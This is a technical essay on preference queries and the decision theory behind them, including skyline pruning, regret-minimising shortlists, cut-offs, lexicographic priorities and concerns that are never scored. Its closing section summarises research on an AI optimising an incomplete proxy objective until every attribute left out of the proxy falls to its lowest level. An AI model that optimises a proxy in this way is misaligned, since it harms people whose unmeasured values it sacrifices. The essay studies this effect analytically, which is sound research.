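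*Preference Queries*, a paper on database searches that return only the records no other record beats, proves that the order of filtering and pruning makes no difference exactly when every record that beats a passing record also passes the filter. If this condition fails, some record passes while a better one doesn't. Filtering that pair first returns the worse record. Pruning first leaves the better one, which the filter then removes, so the result is empty. B and D are such a pair under the ceiling.

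The paper illustrates the condition with a table of books on sale from several vendors, where a cheaper offer beats a more expensive one for the same book. A filter for prices under 15 gives the same result before or after pruning, because anything cheaper than a passing offer also passes. The order does matter when the filter keeps only prices over 15. A filter for one book works in either order, since each offer is compared only with other offers for the same book. Likewise, a system that compares trains only with trains can remove the flights before or after pruning.

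A later paper, *Semantic Optimization Techniques for Preference Queries*, relaxes the condition, requiring it to hold only for data that the database's rules allow. For example, the ceiling of 58 would do no harm if those rules required every plan faster than 58 to cost more than every slower one.

In *An Optimal and Progressive Algorithm for Skyline Queries*, Papadias, Tao and colleagues use the term "constrained skyline" for the result of filtering first. Their example has 13 hotels, each with a price and a distance from the beach, and lower is better for both. The ordinary skyline has three hotels, priced at 9, 2 and 1. For a guest who will consider only prices from 4 to 7, the constrained skyline has three other hotels, priced at 6, 5 and 4. Filtering the finished skyline would leave this guest with nothing, because the lower limit rules out the two cheap hotels after they have already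 excluded better-suited ones from the skyline. The upper limit alone would give the same two hotels in either order.

Papadias and colleagues propose an algorithm that skips any part of the database outside the limits, so it never compares a hotel the guest could take with one they couldn't. But on a million records with three attributes, constrained searches usually took more work than unconstrained ones, and even limits that excluded almost nothing added a lot of work. An operator therefore has a reason to compute one skyline in advance and filter it for each user, which is safe only if the limits are floors rather than ceilings.

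For a shortlist that minimises regret over linear utilities, the order of filtering and pruning matters even with floors. If the system filters first, B and D remain, and it shows B. If it prunes first, A and C remain, and the filter then removes both.

### When the better direction depends on another attribute

A traveller on a night train may want it to be fast if they have only a seat and slow if they have a bed, because a fast train would arrive at four in the morning. Suppose the system scores a seat at 20 for comfort and a bed at 80, and each is available on a slow train (30 for speed) and a fast one (50 for speed). The bed on the fast train dominates the other three plans, so the skyline contains only that plan and omits the one the traveller would have chosen, the bed on the slow train.

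A ceiling can't describe this preference, because the same traveller wants the fast train when only seats are left. The preference violates *preferential independence*, a condition that *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) takes from the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa. Speed is preferentially independent of comfort if the person ranks speeds the same way at every fixed level of comfort.

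Dominance pruning relies on a slightly different assumption, that a higher score never makes a plan worse. This still holds when someone stops caring about further increases in a score. For example, someone who judges a plan by the weaker of its speed and savings scores doesn't care about extra speed once savings is the weaker score, but the skyline still contains their favourite. If a preference reverses, so that a higher score makes a plan worse, pruning can remove the person's favourite plan.

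Independence doesn't guarantee that higher is better, either. Under a stronger condition, *mutual preferential independence*, trade-offs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* and Dyer and Smith's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) both state that an additive function can then represent the person's ranking. Such a function adds up a score for each attribute, and the score for speed may peak at 55 and then fall. Dominance pruning can therefore remove the favourite option of someone with an ideal speed, even if their preferences meet this stronger condition.

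Boutilier and colleagues designed *CP-nets* (conditional preference networks) to record preferences that change with other attributes. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect their preference for it, then ranks its values for every combination of those attributes, with everything else equal. In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. These statements rank all four dinners, from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. In another example, the preferred shirt colour depends on two attributes together, because the person wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one if they differ.

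CP-nets are easy to fill in, but using them to prune a list of plans can be hard because pruning requires deciding whether one given outcome beats another. That decision is NP-hard even when the links between attributes form no loops, according to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), although some special cases are easier. Finding the best possible outcome in a loop-free network is easier, taking time proportional to the network's size.

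### What rescaling can repair

If the system knows that the ideal speed is 55, it can replace the speed score with the distance from 55, where smaller is better. The distances are 45 for A, 5 for B, 45 for C and 0 for D. C now dominates A, and nothing dominates D, so the skyline becomes B, C and D. The dominance guarantee holds again for anyone whose utility never falls as the distance shrinks or the savings grow. If the person also trades distance against savings at a constant rate, the regret guarantee also holds again, and the two-plan shortlist with zero regret is C and D.

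Papadias and colleagues use the same idea in their dynamic skylines. Higher or lower map coordinates don't make a hotel better, since nobody prefers a hotel just for being further east. Once the user supplies a location, the system can compute each hotel's distance from it and prune hotels by distance and price.

Rescaling to a distance also assumes that missing the ideal by the same amount is equally bad on either side. With an ideal of 55, a plan at 61 counts as better than one at 48 with the same savings, but someone who hates arriving early might disagree. The system can avoid this assumption by scoring the shortfall and the overshoot as two separate attributes. Plans on opposite sides of the ideal then never dominate each other, so the skyline may grow.

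A rough estimate of the ideal speed still helps. If the system has only a range of 50 to 60, it can treat faster as better among plans below 50 and slower as better among plans above 60, but it has to keep both B and D. If it has no information about the ideal, it can safely drop a plan only in favour of one with the same speed.

For a floor or a ceiling, the system can add an attribute that is 1 if the plan meets the limit and 0 if it doesn't. With the ceiling of 58 scored this way, B no longer dominates D, because D meets the ceiling and B doesn't. A heavy weight on this attribute does work as a limit, since the attribute already contains the level, but the system needs the level to compute the attribute.

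Rescaling speed alone cannot help the night-train traveller, because the best speed depends on the type of accommodation. The system would need a new attribute that combines the two, such as hours of sleep.

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, assume no direction of preference. They assign a utility to each whole outcome and begin with only an upper and a lower bound on it. The system asks whether the person prefers a given outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and each answer tightens one bound. It then recommends the decision with the smallest worst-case regret. This allows for ceilings, ideal levels and reversals, but each answer is about a single outcome, so with thousands of different plans, a person would tire of the questions long before the system had asked about them all.

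### Evidence that people screen by cut-offs

Marketing researchers have studied cut-offs for decades, usually by asking people to choose repeatedly among products with different features. *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) models choice in two stages. People first reject options that fail a screening rule, then trade off the attributes of the rest. In the paper's camera study, 302 people each made 14 choices among six cameras that varied on eight attributes, with the option of taking none. *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice* (Bell, Lee and Russell) reports that the model fitted best when a camera had to pass every cut-off.

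Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, reanalysed the camera data, added two studies with students, and allowed maximum cut-offs as well as minimum ones. They held back two choices per person to test the predictions.

| Product | People | Used a minimum | Used a maximum | Held-back choices predicted, linear model | Held-back choices predicted, model with both cut-offs |
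|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 302 | 72% | 84% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Printers | 121 | 69% | 3% | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| Smartphones | 148 | 82% | 5% | 58.2% | 62.2% |

The model gave lower prices higher scores, so a participant with a maximum acceptable score rejected cameras for being too cheap. An estimated 67% of the camera participants did this. Wamhoff and Baumgartner's explanation is that people take a low price as a sign of poor quality. If two cameras have identical features, dominance pruning keeps only the cheaper one, which may be the one these participants distrust.

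The cut-off percentages are estimates from a fitted model, not observations of people rejecting options. The model with cut-offs also predicted the held-back choices only one to four percentage points better than the linear model, so these data are fairly weak evidence for cut-offs. But researchers who design such studies usually leave out features that people would reject outright, so firm limits may be more common outside the laboratory.

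Studies of which products people consider at all give stronger support. Hauser (2011), in *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics (and the fast-and-frugal paradigm)*, describes research by a large American carmaker in which 76% of consumers decided which cars to consider by rules that allowed no trade-offs. With 53 product features involved, such rules described their decisions much better than additive models did. He also reports that people typically screen out more than 90% of the brands on the market. Laroche, Kim and Matsui (2003), in *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?*, compared five rules for choosing which beer brands and fast food outlets to consider, and found that people most often required an option to meet every cut-off.

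Hauser adds that rules without trade-offs often predict preferences better than linear models when features are negatively correlated, as they are among the plans on a skyline.

### Limits that bend

A cut-off in a study may only be a shortcut. Hauser (2014) argues in *Consideration-set heuristics* that when there are many products, it is rational to screen them by simple rules before comparing a few in detail. In Bell and colleagues' model, car buyers choose a screening rule by weighing the effort it saves against the value of the cars it excludes. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* also gives an economic reason for screening. On data from a commercial study, its model predicted about as well as a rule that requires an option to pass every cut-off. If people screen to save effort, they might drop a cut-off when software makes the comparison for them.

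People may also move a limit once they see what they would give up by keeping it. Bell and colleagues let each buyer have different cut-offs for different cars, and suggest that someone might accept worse fuel economy in return for more power, or after talking to a persuasive salesperson. This is an assumption of their model, not something they observed. Wamhoff and Baumgartner could not compute one standard measure of fit on the held-back choices because people may choose options that the model has screened out. Such choices could mean that people relax their limits, or just that the model put the cut-offs in the wrong place. None of these studies tested this directly by asking people for their limits, showing them good plans just outside those limits, and counting how many they took.

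The shortlist of A and C still fails if the limits can bend. A limit that bends works like the penalty described earlier, and even a very soft floor is enough for B to beat both A and C: each point below it need only take just over a twelfth of a point off the average score. D, however, beats B only if each point of speed above the ceiling of 58 takes off more than 2.5 points, five times what a point of speed normally adds, even when the floors are firm. A traveller with a softer ceiling would choose B, which is on the skyline.

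Strict filtering can remove an option the user would prefer when the stated limit is flexible. The fifth plan, at (100, 39), falls one point short of the savings minimum of 40. A traveller who set that minimum might gladly give up one point of savings for so much speed, but the filter removes the plan before the traveller can decide.

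## Strict priorities among concerns

A hard constraint stops mattering once a plan meets it, but a strict priority affects the ranking however good the plans are. Under a *lexicographic priority*, a lower concern counts only between plans that tie on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. A traveller who puts speed strictly first and savings second ranks the four plans in the order A (100 for speed and 10 for savings), B (60 and 45), D (55 and 40) and C (10 and 100). A traveller who puts savings first prefers C. The shortlist of A and C therefore contains both of these travellers' favourites, although it had no acceptable plan for the traveller with two floors.

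### An ordering without a utility function

Both guarantees require a utility function, but a lexicographic ordering may not have one. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that if speed and savings can each take any value in a continuous range, no rule that gives each plan a real number can reproduce the ordering.

Suppose there were such a rule. For any speed s, the plan (s, 100) is better than (s, 0), so there is a gap between their utilities on the number line. A faster plan is better than (s, 100) even if it saves nothing, so the gaps for different speeds never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each speed would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous range has more speeds than there are fractions, so the rule can't exist.

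Theorists have avoided this problem by allowing utilities to be lists of numbers or to include infinitely small amounts. Neither approach helps with regret ratios, because dividing one list by another does not give a percentage, and if savings contribute only infinitely small amounts, losing all of them counts as a loss of practically 0%.

### Steep weights on a finite list

Debreu's result does not apply to a finite list of plans, because a weighted sum with steep enough weights puts the plans in the same order. The weight on speed only has to be large enough that the smallest difference in speed outweighs the largest difference in savings. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, giving each attribute 101 times the weight of the next one down is enough. With six attributes, the first then weighs about ten billion times as much as the last.

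Those weights would be absurd for a person to state, but they still define a linear utility, so a shortlist with a maximum regret ratio of exactly zero has to satisfy it. The shortlist must therefore contain the lexicographic favourite or a plan with identical scores. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* proves more generally that the favourite is always a corner of the outer edge, whichever order the concerns come in. Suppose the favourite were instead a blend of other plans. No plan is faster than the favourite, so all the plans in the blend must be exactly as fast. Among plans with that speed, none has higher savings, so they must tie on savings too, and so on down the list until they all have the favourite's scores.

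The skyline also contains the favourite, because any plan that dominated it would be better on the first attribute where the two differ and would therefore rank above it.

Steep weights don't always work when plans vary continuously. They do work in linear programmes, and *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a formula for how steep they must be. The required steepness doesn't depend on the numerical limits in the constraints, so the same weights still work if, say, the budget changes. Steep weights can fail when the trade-off is curved. Suppose the available plans form a quarter circle from (100, 0) to (0, 100), with speed listed first and savings second. Someone who gives speed strict priority wants (100, 0), but a sum that weights speed a hundred times as heavily as savings picks about (99.995, 1), and any positive weight on savings gives up some speed.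 *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), a paper on controllers that plan ahead under ranked requirements, proves that positive weights reproduce the lexicographic solution only if that solution is strictly supported, with every weight above zero.

### What a small tolerance gives away

Few systems require exactly zero regret, since that means keeping every corner point. *A Fully Dynamic Algorithm for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (2020), for example, allows a tolerance, and any tolerance above zero can exclude the option a lexicographic user likes best.

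Suppose plan P scores 100 for speed and 20 for savings, while plan Q scores 99 and 90. If the system shows only Q, the largest loss is 1%, for someone who cares only about speed. With a tolerance of 1%, the system can therefore drop P. But a traveller who puts speed strictly first prefers P, because no amount of savings makes up for the lost point of speed. A tighter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because a plan at (99.9, 90) would replace P within a tolerance of 0.1%.

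The same paper uses a looser measure, which compares the shortlist with each person's k-th best plan instead of their best. If P and Q are the only plans and k is 2, a shortlist of only Q has zero regret, because Q is always at least second best.

Some algorithms protect the favourite anyway. Cube's shortlist always includes, for each attribute, a plan with the top score, so someone with a strict first priority can lose their favourite only if several plans tie for the top score. This protection comes from how Cube builds its shortlist, and the regret ratio doesn't measure it.

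### Priorities with a threshold

Few people would care about the difference between a speed of 99.9 and a speed of 100. Suppose a traveller still puts speed first but treats speeds within a point of each other as tied. Given R at (100, 20) and T at (99.9, 60), this traveller takes T, because the speeds tie and T is 40 points better on the second attribute.

Over all linear utilities, showing R without T is clearly a mistake, because someone who cares only about savings would lose 67%. But suppose the traveller says that speed comes first, so the system considers only weights of 0.99 or more on speed. At 0.99, R is worth 99.2 and T is worth 99.5, so dropping T loses 0.3%, and at higher weights the loss is even smaller. Because the system restricted the weights to match the traveller's stated priority, it records the loss of the traveller's favourite as negligible.

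*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) calls a priority of this kind a *lexicographic semiorder*. An employer might regard intelligence as far more important than experience, but ignore differences of up to three points in intelligence scores because the tests are unreliable. The rule seems sensible, but it can make preferences circular. In one version of Tversky's example, speed is the first concern, with a threshold of 10 points. Plan L scores 20 for speed and 60 for savings, M scores 30 and 40, and N scores 40 and 20.

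| Plans shown | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| L and M | Savings, because the speeds count as tied | L |
| M and N | Savings, because the speeds count as tied | M |
| L and N | Speed | N |

Each plan loses to one of the others, so no utility function fits these choices and "the best plan" has no obvious meaning. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) defines a procedure that still selects a plan. The person takes the concerns in order and at each step drops every plan that falls short of a remaining plan by more than the threshold. When all three plans are available, the person drops L first because it is 20 points slower than N. M then beats N on savings and is chosen.

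Even a shortlist with zero linear regret can fail this person. M lies exactly halfway between L and N, so no weighted sum ranks it above both, and a system that minimises regret can show only L and N. The person then takes N instead of M. Removing N, which the person would not have chosen from the full list, also changes the choice. If the system shows only L and M, the person switches from M to L. Someone with a utility function would always make the same choice from a shortlist that includes their favourite as from the full list.

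Dominance pruning remains safe under Manzini and Mariotti's procedure. Whenever a dominated plan survives a step, the plan that dominates it also survives, so pruning removes only plans that the procedure would have eliminated or that would have tied with a plan on the skyline.

### Evidence for semiorders

Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, and the gambles with better odds had the higher expected value. He expected some people to ignore a one-step difference in the odds and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Of 18 Harvard students, 8 showed this pattern in a first session and went on to the main experiment, which presented each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of them made circular choices, which violate transitivity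 (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and the violation was statistically significant for five.

A second experiment asked students to choose between college applicants, and 15 of the 36 students passed the initial selection. Among these 15, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced circular choices, compared with the 20% expected from people with consistent but wavering preferences. But the instructions had told the students that intellectual ability would be the most important factor and that the scores might be unreliable, which comes close to describing the rule.

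Tversky was looking for conditions that produce circular choices and did not try to estimate how common such choices are. Other researchers have still disputed his result. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to a statistical analysis that did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking.

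Transitive choices could still come from a strict priority without a threshold, so a more direct test is whether people add up small advantages. Someone who follows a semiorder considers one attribute at a time, so two differences that are each too small to determine the choice can't determine it together. Birnbaum (2010) reports four studies of choices between gambles in which most people did add up small advantages across attributes. Very few made the circular choices predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of the semiorder. This is the strongest evidence here against strict priorities, though it concerns small bets, where people have little reason to refuse a trade-off.

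Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person who can only sort options into good, neutral and bad on each criterion can produce any pattern of choices between pairs, given enough criteria. A semiorder that fits someone's choices is therefore weak evidence of their priorities unless the researcher fixed the criteria in advance.

### Priorities as shortcuts

Tversky suggested that people may use a semiorder as an approximation because weighing everything is hard, and that it may usually match their "true preference" very well. In his example, a car buyer starts with a $2,089 model and accepts one accessory after another, each cheap compared with the car, until the total is $2,593. Once the buyer sees the total, they may stop ignoring the small price differences and prefer the basic car after all.

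In 1972 Tversky proposed another rule of this kind, *elimination by aspects*. The person picks a feature, discards the options without it, and repeats this with other features. This resembles the screening by cut-offs described earlier, but it continues until one option is left. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* describes a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then goes by distance from the beach, then by guest reviews. In Tversky's version the order of the features is partly random, so the same person can choose different hotels on different days.

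Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, studied a version of this shortcut that takes yes-or-no features in a fixed order of importance. They compared it with a weighted sum whose weights follow the same order but are otherwise unknown. In the simplest case, there are two options with three features each, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The shortcut is certain to find the better option in 31 cases out of 32, whatever the weights. The exception is a choice between an option with only the top feature and one with only the other two. The shortcut picks the first, which is worth half as much as the second if the weights are equal. The guarantee weakens as options and features are added, but only slowly in their calculations, which go up to ten of each.

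These results are calculated from a model, not from observed choices. They also assume that the features of an option are independent or tend to occur together, and Baucells and colleagues leave negative correlation for later work. The agreement may therefore be worse on a skyline, where the scores conflict. The result can also depend on how scores are turned into yes-or-no features. The shortcut picks P over Q if "fast" means the fastest plan available, but it picks Q for its savings if "fast" means a speed of at least 90, because both plans then qualify.

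### People who refuse trade-offs

Moral concerns are a better candidate for real priorities. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they will not trade for anything else, such as the survival of a species. People who hold such a *protected value* reject an act that violates it, however large the benefits. Baron and Spranca also found that these people tend to regard a small violation as no better than a large one.

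That last finding affects how a system should score the concern. Suppose it gives 100 to a plan that destroys no old forest and 99 to a plan that destroys a little. These plans are then like P and Q, and a 1% tolerance lets the system drop the only plan that such a person would accept. If the system instead scores any destruction as 0, a shortlist without a harmless plan has a regret ratio of 100% for someone who cares only about the forest. Any regret limit below 100% then keeps at least one harmless plan if any exist, though perhaps not the best one. This scoring doesn't protect priorities that the system leaves unscored.

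Protected values may also be less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often compromised when the harm was small or unlikely, or after they had tried to think of counterexamples. Some of these values seem to be rules that people state too broadly. But a person who compromises after thinking about a case has chosen the trade-off themselves, which is different from a system choosing it for them by dropping the plan.

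### What "speed comes first" should mean to a system

If speed is a strict priority, dropping P removes the traveller's first choice, and the 1% figure badly understates the loss. If "speed comes first" is a shortcut, the loss is at most 1% and probably zero, because P beats Q only for someone who values a point of speed more than 70 points of savings.

The reverse is true for R and T. A traveller with a strict priority wants R and loses nothing when the system drops T. Someone who uses the phrase loosely, and would count speed twice as heavily as savings, values R at 73.3 and T at 86.6. That person loses 15% when the system drops T, fifty times the loss the system calculated by taking the phrase to mean a weight of 0.99.

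## Concerns that were never scored

The strict priorities above concerned speed and savings, which the system measures, but people also choose for reasons it does not score. A buyer who wants a diesel would choose the Volkswagen Jetta TDI, the only diesel in the car dealer's table. Dominance pruning removes that car, and including it in a shortlist would not reduce regret over linear utilities.

The table shows how much a buyer would have to value a diesel engine to prefer the Jetta. Alice, who puts most of her weight on horsepower, values the Jetta at 118 and the Altima at 165.4, so a diesel engine would have to be worth more than 47.4 points to her. Nanongkai and colleagues also list the utilities of a buyer with the opposite weights, who values the Jetta at 52 and the Fusion at 71. For that buyer, a diesel engine would have to be worth more than 19 points.

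In the travel example, suppose the traveller can cancel plan D for a full refund, while the other three plans are final. D scores 55 for speed and 40 for savings, and B beats it by five points on each, so every pruning rule described so far removes D from this list unless the traveller has first supplied a limit or an ideal level. Someone who isn't sure the trip will happen might gladly give up five points on each score to be able to get a refund. The earlier repairs, such as rescaling a score or filtering before pruning, can't help because reversibility has no score to rescale or filter.

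### Why scores alone guarantee nothing

Any pruning rule that uses only the table of scores and leaves out at least one plan can have a regret ratio of 100%. This happens when an omitted plan is the only one that meets some unscored concern, and a person's utility is 1 for a plan that meets the concern and 0 for any other. The best available utility is then 1, but every plan on the shortlist is worth 0. No rule of this kind can prevent this, because the table of scores is the same whichever plan meets the concern.

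The earlier proof about monotone utilities relied on a skyline plan being missing. Here the regret ratio can be 100% when any plan is missing, even if the system shows the whole skyline. Removing one of two plans with identical scores isn't safe either, since the traveller may be able to cancel only one of them.

This can happen even when the person takes the scores into account. Someone who values a refundable plan at the average of its scores and a non-refundable plan at nothing would lose 100% without D. If a non-refundable plan is instead worth half its average, D is worth 47.5 and A and C are worth 27.5 each, so the loss is 42%.

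Picking the shortlist at random doesn't solve the problem. The plans' chances of making the shortlist add up to the number of places on it, so with 1,000 plans and ten places, at least one plan has a chance of 1% or less. If only that plan meets someone's concern, that person will lose everything at least 99% of the time.

A rule can keep more options by not assuming that higher scores are better. Özer and Wolfert (2026) examine such a rule in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*. It keeps a separate skyline for every combination of directions. With two attributes there are four: more of both, less of both, and more of either one with less of the other. They built the rule to test preferences that peak in the middle of a range, but it can still discard the favourite. If the available plans fill a rectangle, each skyline is a single corner, and the rule discards every other plan. An unscored concern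 could favour any of the discarded plans.

The proof depends on choosing the concern after learning which plan is missing, so it describes the worst case and doesn't show how often people lose out. A more useful answer requires an assumption about either how much the concern matters or how it varies from plan to plan.

### When the concern has limited weight

Suppose a person's utility is f + g, where f depends only on the scores and g is what the unscored concern adds, anywhere from 0 to G. Let M be the highest value of f among all plans, and let r be the shortlist's regret ratio for f. The shortlist then contains a plan worth at least (1 − r) × M, even if that plan does nothing for the concern. No plan anywhere is worth more than M + G. The difference between these two figures limits the loss:

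loss ≤ r × M + G

With a regret ratio of 5%, a maximum score of 100 and an unscored concern worth up to 30 points, the person loses at most 35 points. The loss reaches 35 if, for example, a dropped plan is worth 100 for its scores and 30 for the concern, while the best plan on the shortlist is worth 95 for its scores and 0 for the concern. The person then loses 35 of 130 points, or 27%, while the system reports 5%.

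A traveller averages the two travel scores and values a refund at 30 points. The shortlist of A and C has no regret on the scores, so the bound on this traveller's loss is 30 points. D is worth 77.5 points to the traveller, and A and C are worth 55 each, so the actual loss is 22.5 points, or 29% of D's value.

Better pruning reduces only the first term. In the example with a 35-point bound, cutting the regret ratio from 5% to 1% lowers the bound to 31, and showing the full skyline lowers it to 30. Those 30 points remain unless the system scores the concern or stops removing plans.

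The proof uses only the range of g, so the concern can interact with the scores. For example, a refund might matter more on an expensive trip. If the concern can also count against a plan, G is the most it can add plus the most it can subtract. But G has to cover everything unscored at once, so five concerns worth up to ten points each give a G of 50. If the person would never trade a concern away, no finite G is large enough and the bound is useless.

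### How many skyline plans one missing attribute removes

We can also estimate how many good plans pruning removes when one attribute is missing. This requires the size of the skyline, which is known for the simplest kind of data. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, give the expected number of skyline plans when the attributes are statistically independent and plans rarely tie on any of them. If E(n, d) is the expected number for n plans and d attributes, then E(n, 1) = 1 and

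E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n

This follows from sorting the plans from best to worst on the last attribute. Only earlier plans can then dominate the i-th plan, since later ones are worse on that attribute. The i-th plan is therefore on the skyline exactly when none of the first i plans dominates it on the other d − 1 attributes. On average, E(i, d − 1) of those i plans are undominated on these attributes, and because the attributes are independent, each plan is equally likely to be one of them. The i-th plan's chance of being on the skyline is thus E(i, d − 1)/i, and adding up these chances for all the plans gives the skyline's expected size.

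For 1,000 plans, leaving one attribute unscored has the following effect.

| Attributes that matter | Expected skyline with all scored | Expected skyline with one unscored | Share of the skyline lost | Chance of keeping the plan that is best on the unscored attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 | 87% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 28.8 | 7.5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 76.5 | 28.8 | 62% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 157.5 | 76.5 | 51% | 7.6% |
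| 6 | 269.6 | 157.5 | 42% | 15.7% |

If four attributes matter but the system scores only three, the skyline is missing about 48 of the 76.5 plans that belong on it, on average. It contains 28.8 of the 1,000 plans. Because the fourth attribute is unrelated to the scores, someone who chooses by that attribute alone has the same chance of finding their favourite on the skyline as of finding a plan picked at random, about 3%.

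People who care about all four attributes are much more likely to keep their favourite plan. If the scores are spread evenly over their ranges and someone weights the four attributes equally, the chance is about three in four by a rough calculation. The plan with the highest total is usually close to the top on every attribute, so few plans beat it on all three of the scored ones. The 62% therefore overstates the harm to someone with balanced tastes, because many of the missing plans are good mainly on the unscored attribute.

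These figures assume that the system shows all the remaining skyline plans. Suppose it shows only ten of the 1,000. If the concern is independent of the scores, the plan that is best on the concern has a 1% chance of being shown, the same as if the ten were picked at random, however the system uses the scores to pick them.

### Correlated attributes

Real attributes are rarely independent. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) proves that, with two or more attributes, the expected skyline size for n plans can be anywhere from 1 to n. If the attributes are positively dependent in the paper's sense, roughly that high scores tend to occur together, the expected skyline is no larger than if they were independent. If they move together perfectly, one plan is best on everything. Negative dependence makes the expected skyline at least as large as under independence, and if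 every plan's scores add up to the same total, no plan dominates another.

In an intermediate case, the scores share a budget that plans don't always use in full. If 1,000 plans are spread evenly over all combinations of three non-negative scores whose total stays within a limit, about 240 are on the skyline, compared with 28.8 if the scores are independent. The best plan for a concern unrelated to the scores then has a 24% chance of being on the skyline. Conflict between the scored attributes therefore makes that plan more likely to be kept, but only if the system can show a skyline that large.

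Coarse scores have the opposite effect. Godfrey and colleagues note that repeated values along an attribute shrink the expected skyline, at least until complete duplicates become common. For example, scoring hotels by whole stars creates many ties, and a tie on one attribute makes it easier for one hotel to dominate another.

The correlation between the concern and the scores matters even more. A buyer who cares about carbon emissions is fairly safe with the dealer's table, because emissions are closely tied to fuel economy and the Prius is on the skyline. Reversibility is harder to protect because refundable tickets usually cost more than non-refundable ones. The plans that are best for a cautious traveller therefore tend to score badly on savings, and they are kept less often than the estimate that assumes independence suggests. If a concern ranked plans in the reverse order of every score,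 its best plan would have the worst scores on the list.

Some attributes can be left out without changing the skyline. Specialists call these attributes nonessential, and *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions* (2007) combines two methods for finding them in linear problems. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues use correlation analysis to look for overlapping objectives, aiming to keep the list short enough for people to weigh. They warn that removing an objective can lose information that distinguishes the options. Both approaches need data on an attribute to judge whether it can be left out, so neither can show that it is safe to omit a concern nobody measured.

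### What happens when the generator optimises the scores

The list of plans has been fixed so far, but a generator that searches for high-scoring plans changes what is on it. A generator that optimises savings will replace refundable tickets with cheaper non-refundable ones, and after enough rounds there may be no plan like D left to prune. The regret ratio does not measure this loss, because it compares the shortlist only with the plans the generator produced. The shortlist can have zero regret even if every one of those plans leaves the same concern unmet.

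The amount lost depends on how many plans the generator tries and how strongly the concern conflicts with the scores. Suppose a plan's overall score and its value on the concern both follow bell curves, with a correlation of −0.5. The best-scoring of ten plans is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on score and 0.77 below it on the concern. For the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, the figures are 3.24 above and 1.62 below. Selection causes this loss only when higher scores tend to come with lower values on the concern. If the correlation were zero, the selected plan's expected value on the concern would stay at the mean however many plans the generator tried.

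*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete set of attributes makes a person worse off without limit. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising any attribute uses limited resources. A robot is given a *proxy*, an objective that rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L. It gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

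They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher on its objective.

Whether that final state is bad depends on how the traveller values each attribute. Suppose a plan can divide 150 points among speed, savings and flexibility, and the generator scores only the first two. The plan ends with 75 points on each of those and none on flexibility. A traveller who adds up the three attributes loses nothing, since the total is still 150. A traveller who adds up their square roots gets 17.3 from this plan but would have got 21.2 from an even split, a loss of 18%. This traveller loses out because the first few points of flexibility are worth more to them than the last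 few points of speed.

The second theorem gives an exact condition for this. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Then, for any chosen level, however low, a sufficiently low floor on any one attribute outside the proxy guarantees that full optimisation will push utility down to that level or below. The result doesn't depend on the robot's algorithm or on which attributes the proxy includes. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some level, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to at least that level.

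Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. Define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained by spending a little more of the limited resource on it. The set is compact if three things hold:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually falls to zero
- utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
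- the resource cost of raising an attribute by one unit never drops below some positive amount

The traveller who adds up the attributes doesn't meet the first part of the theorem's conditions, because each point of speed is worth the same however many there are. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a linear utility combined with a linear budget, although linear utilities cause much trouble elsewhere. It applies when there are diminishing returns, which most economists regard as normal.

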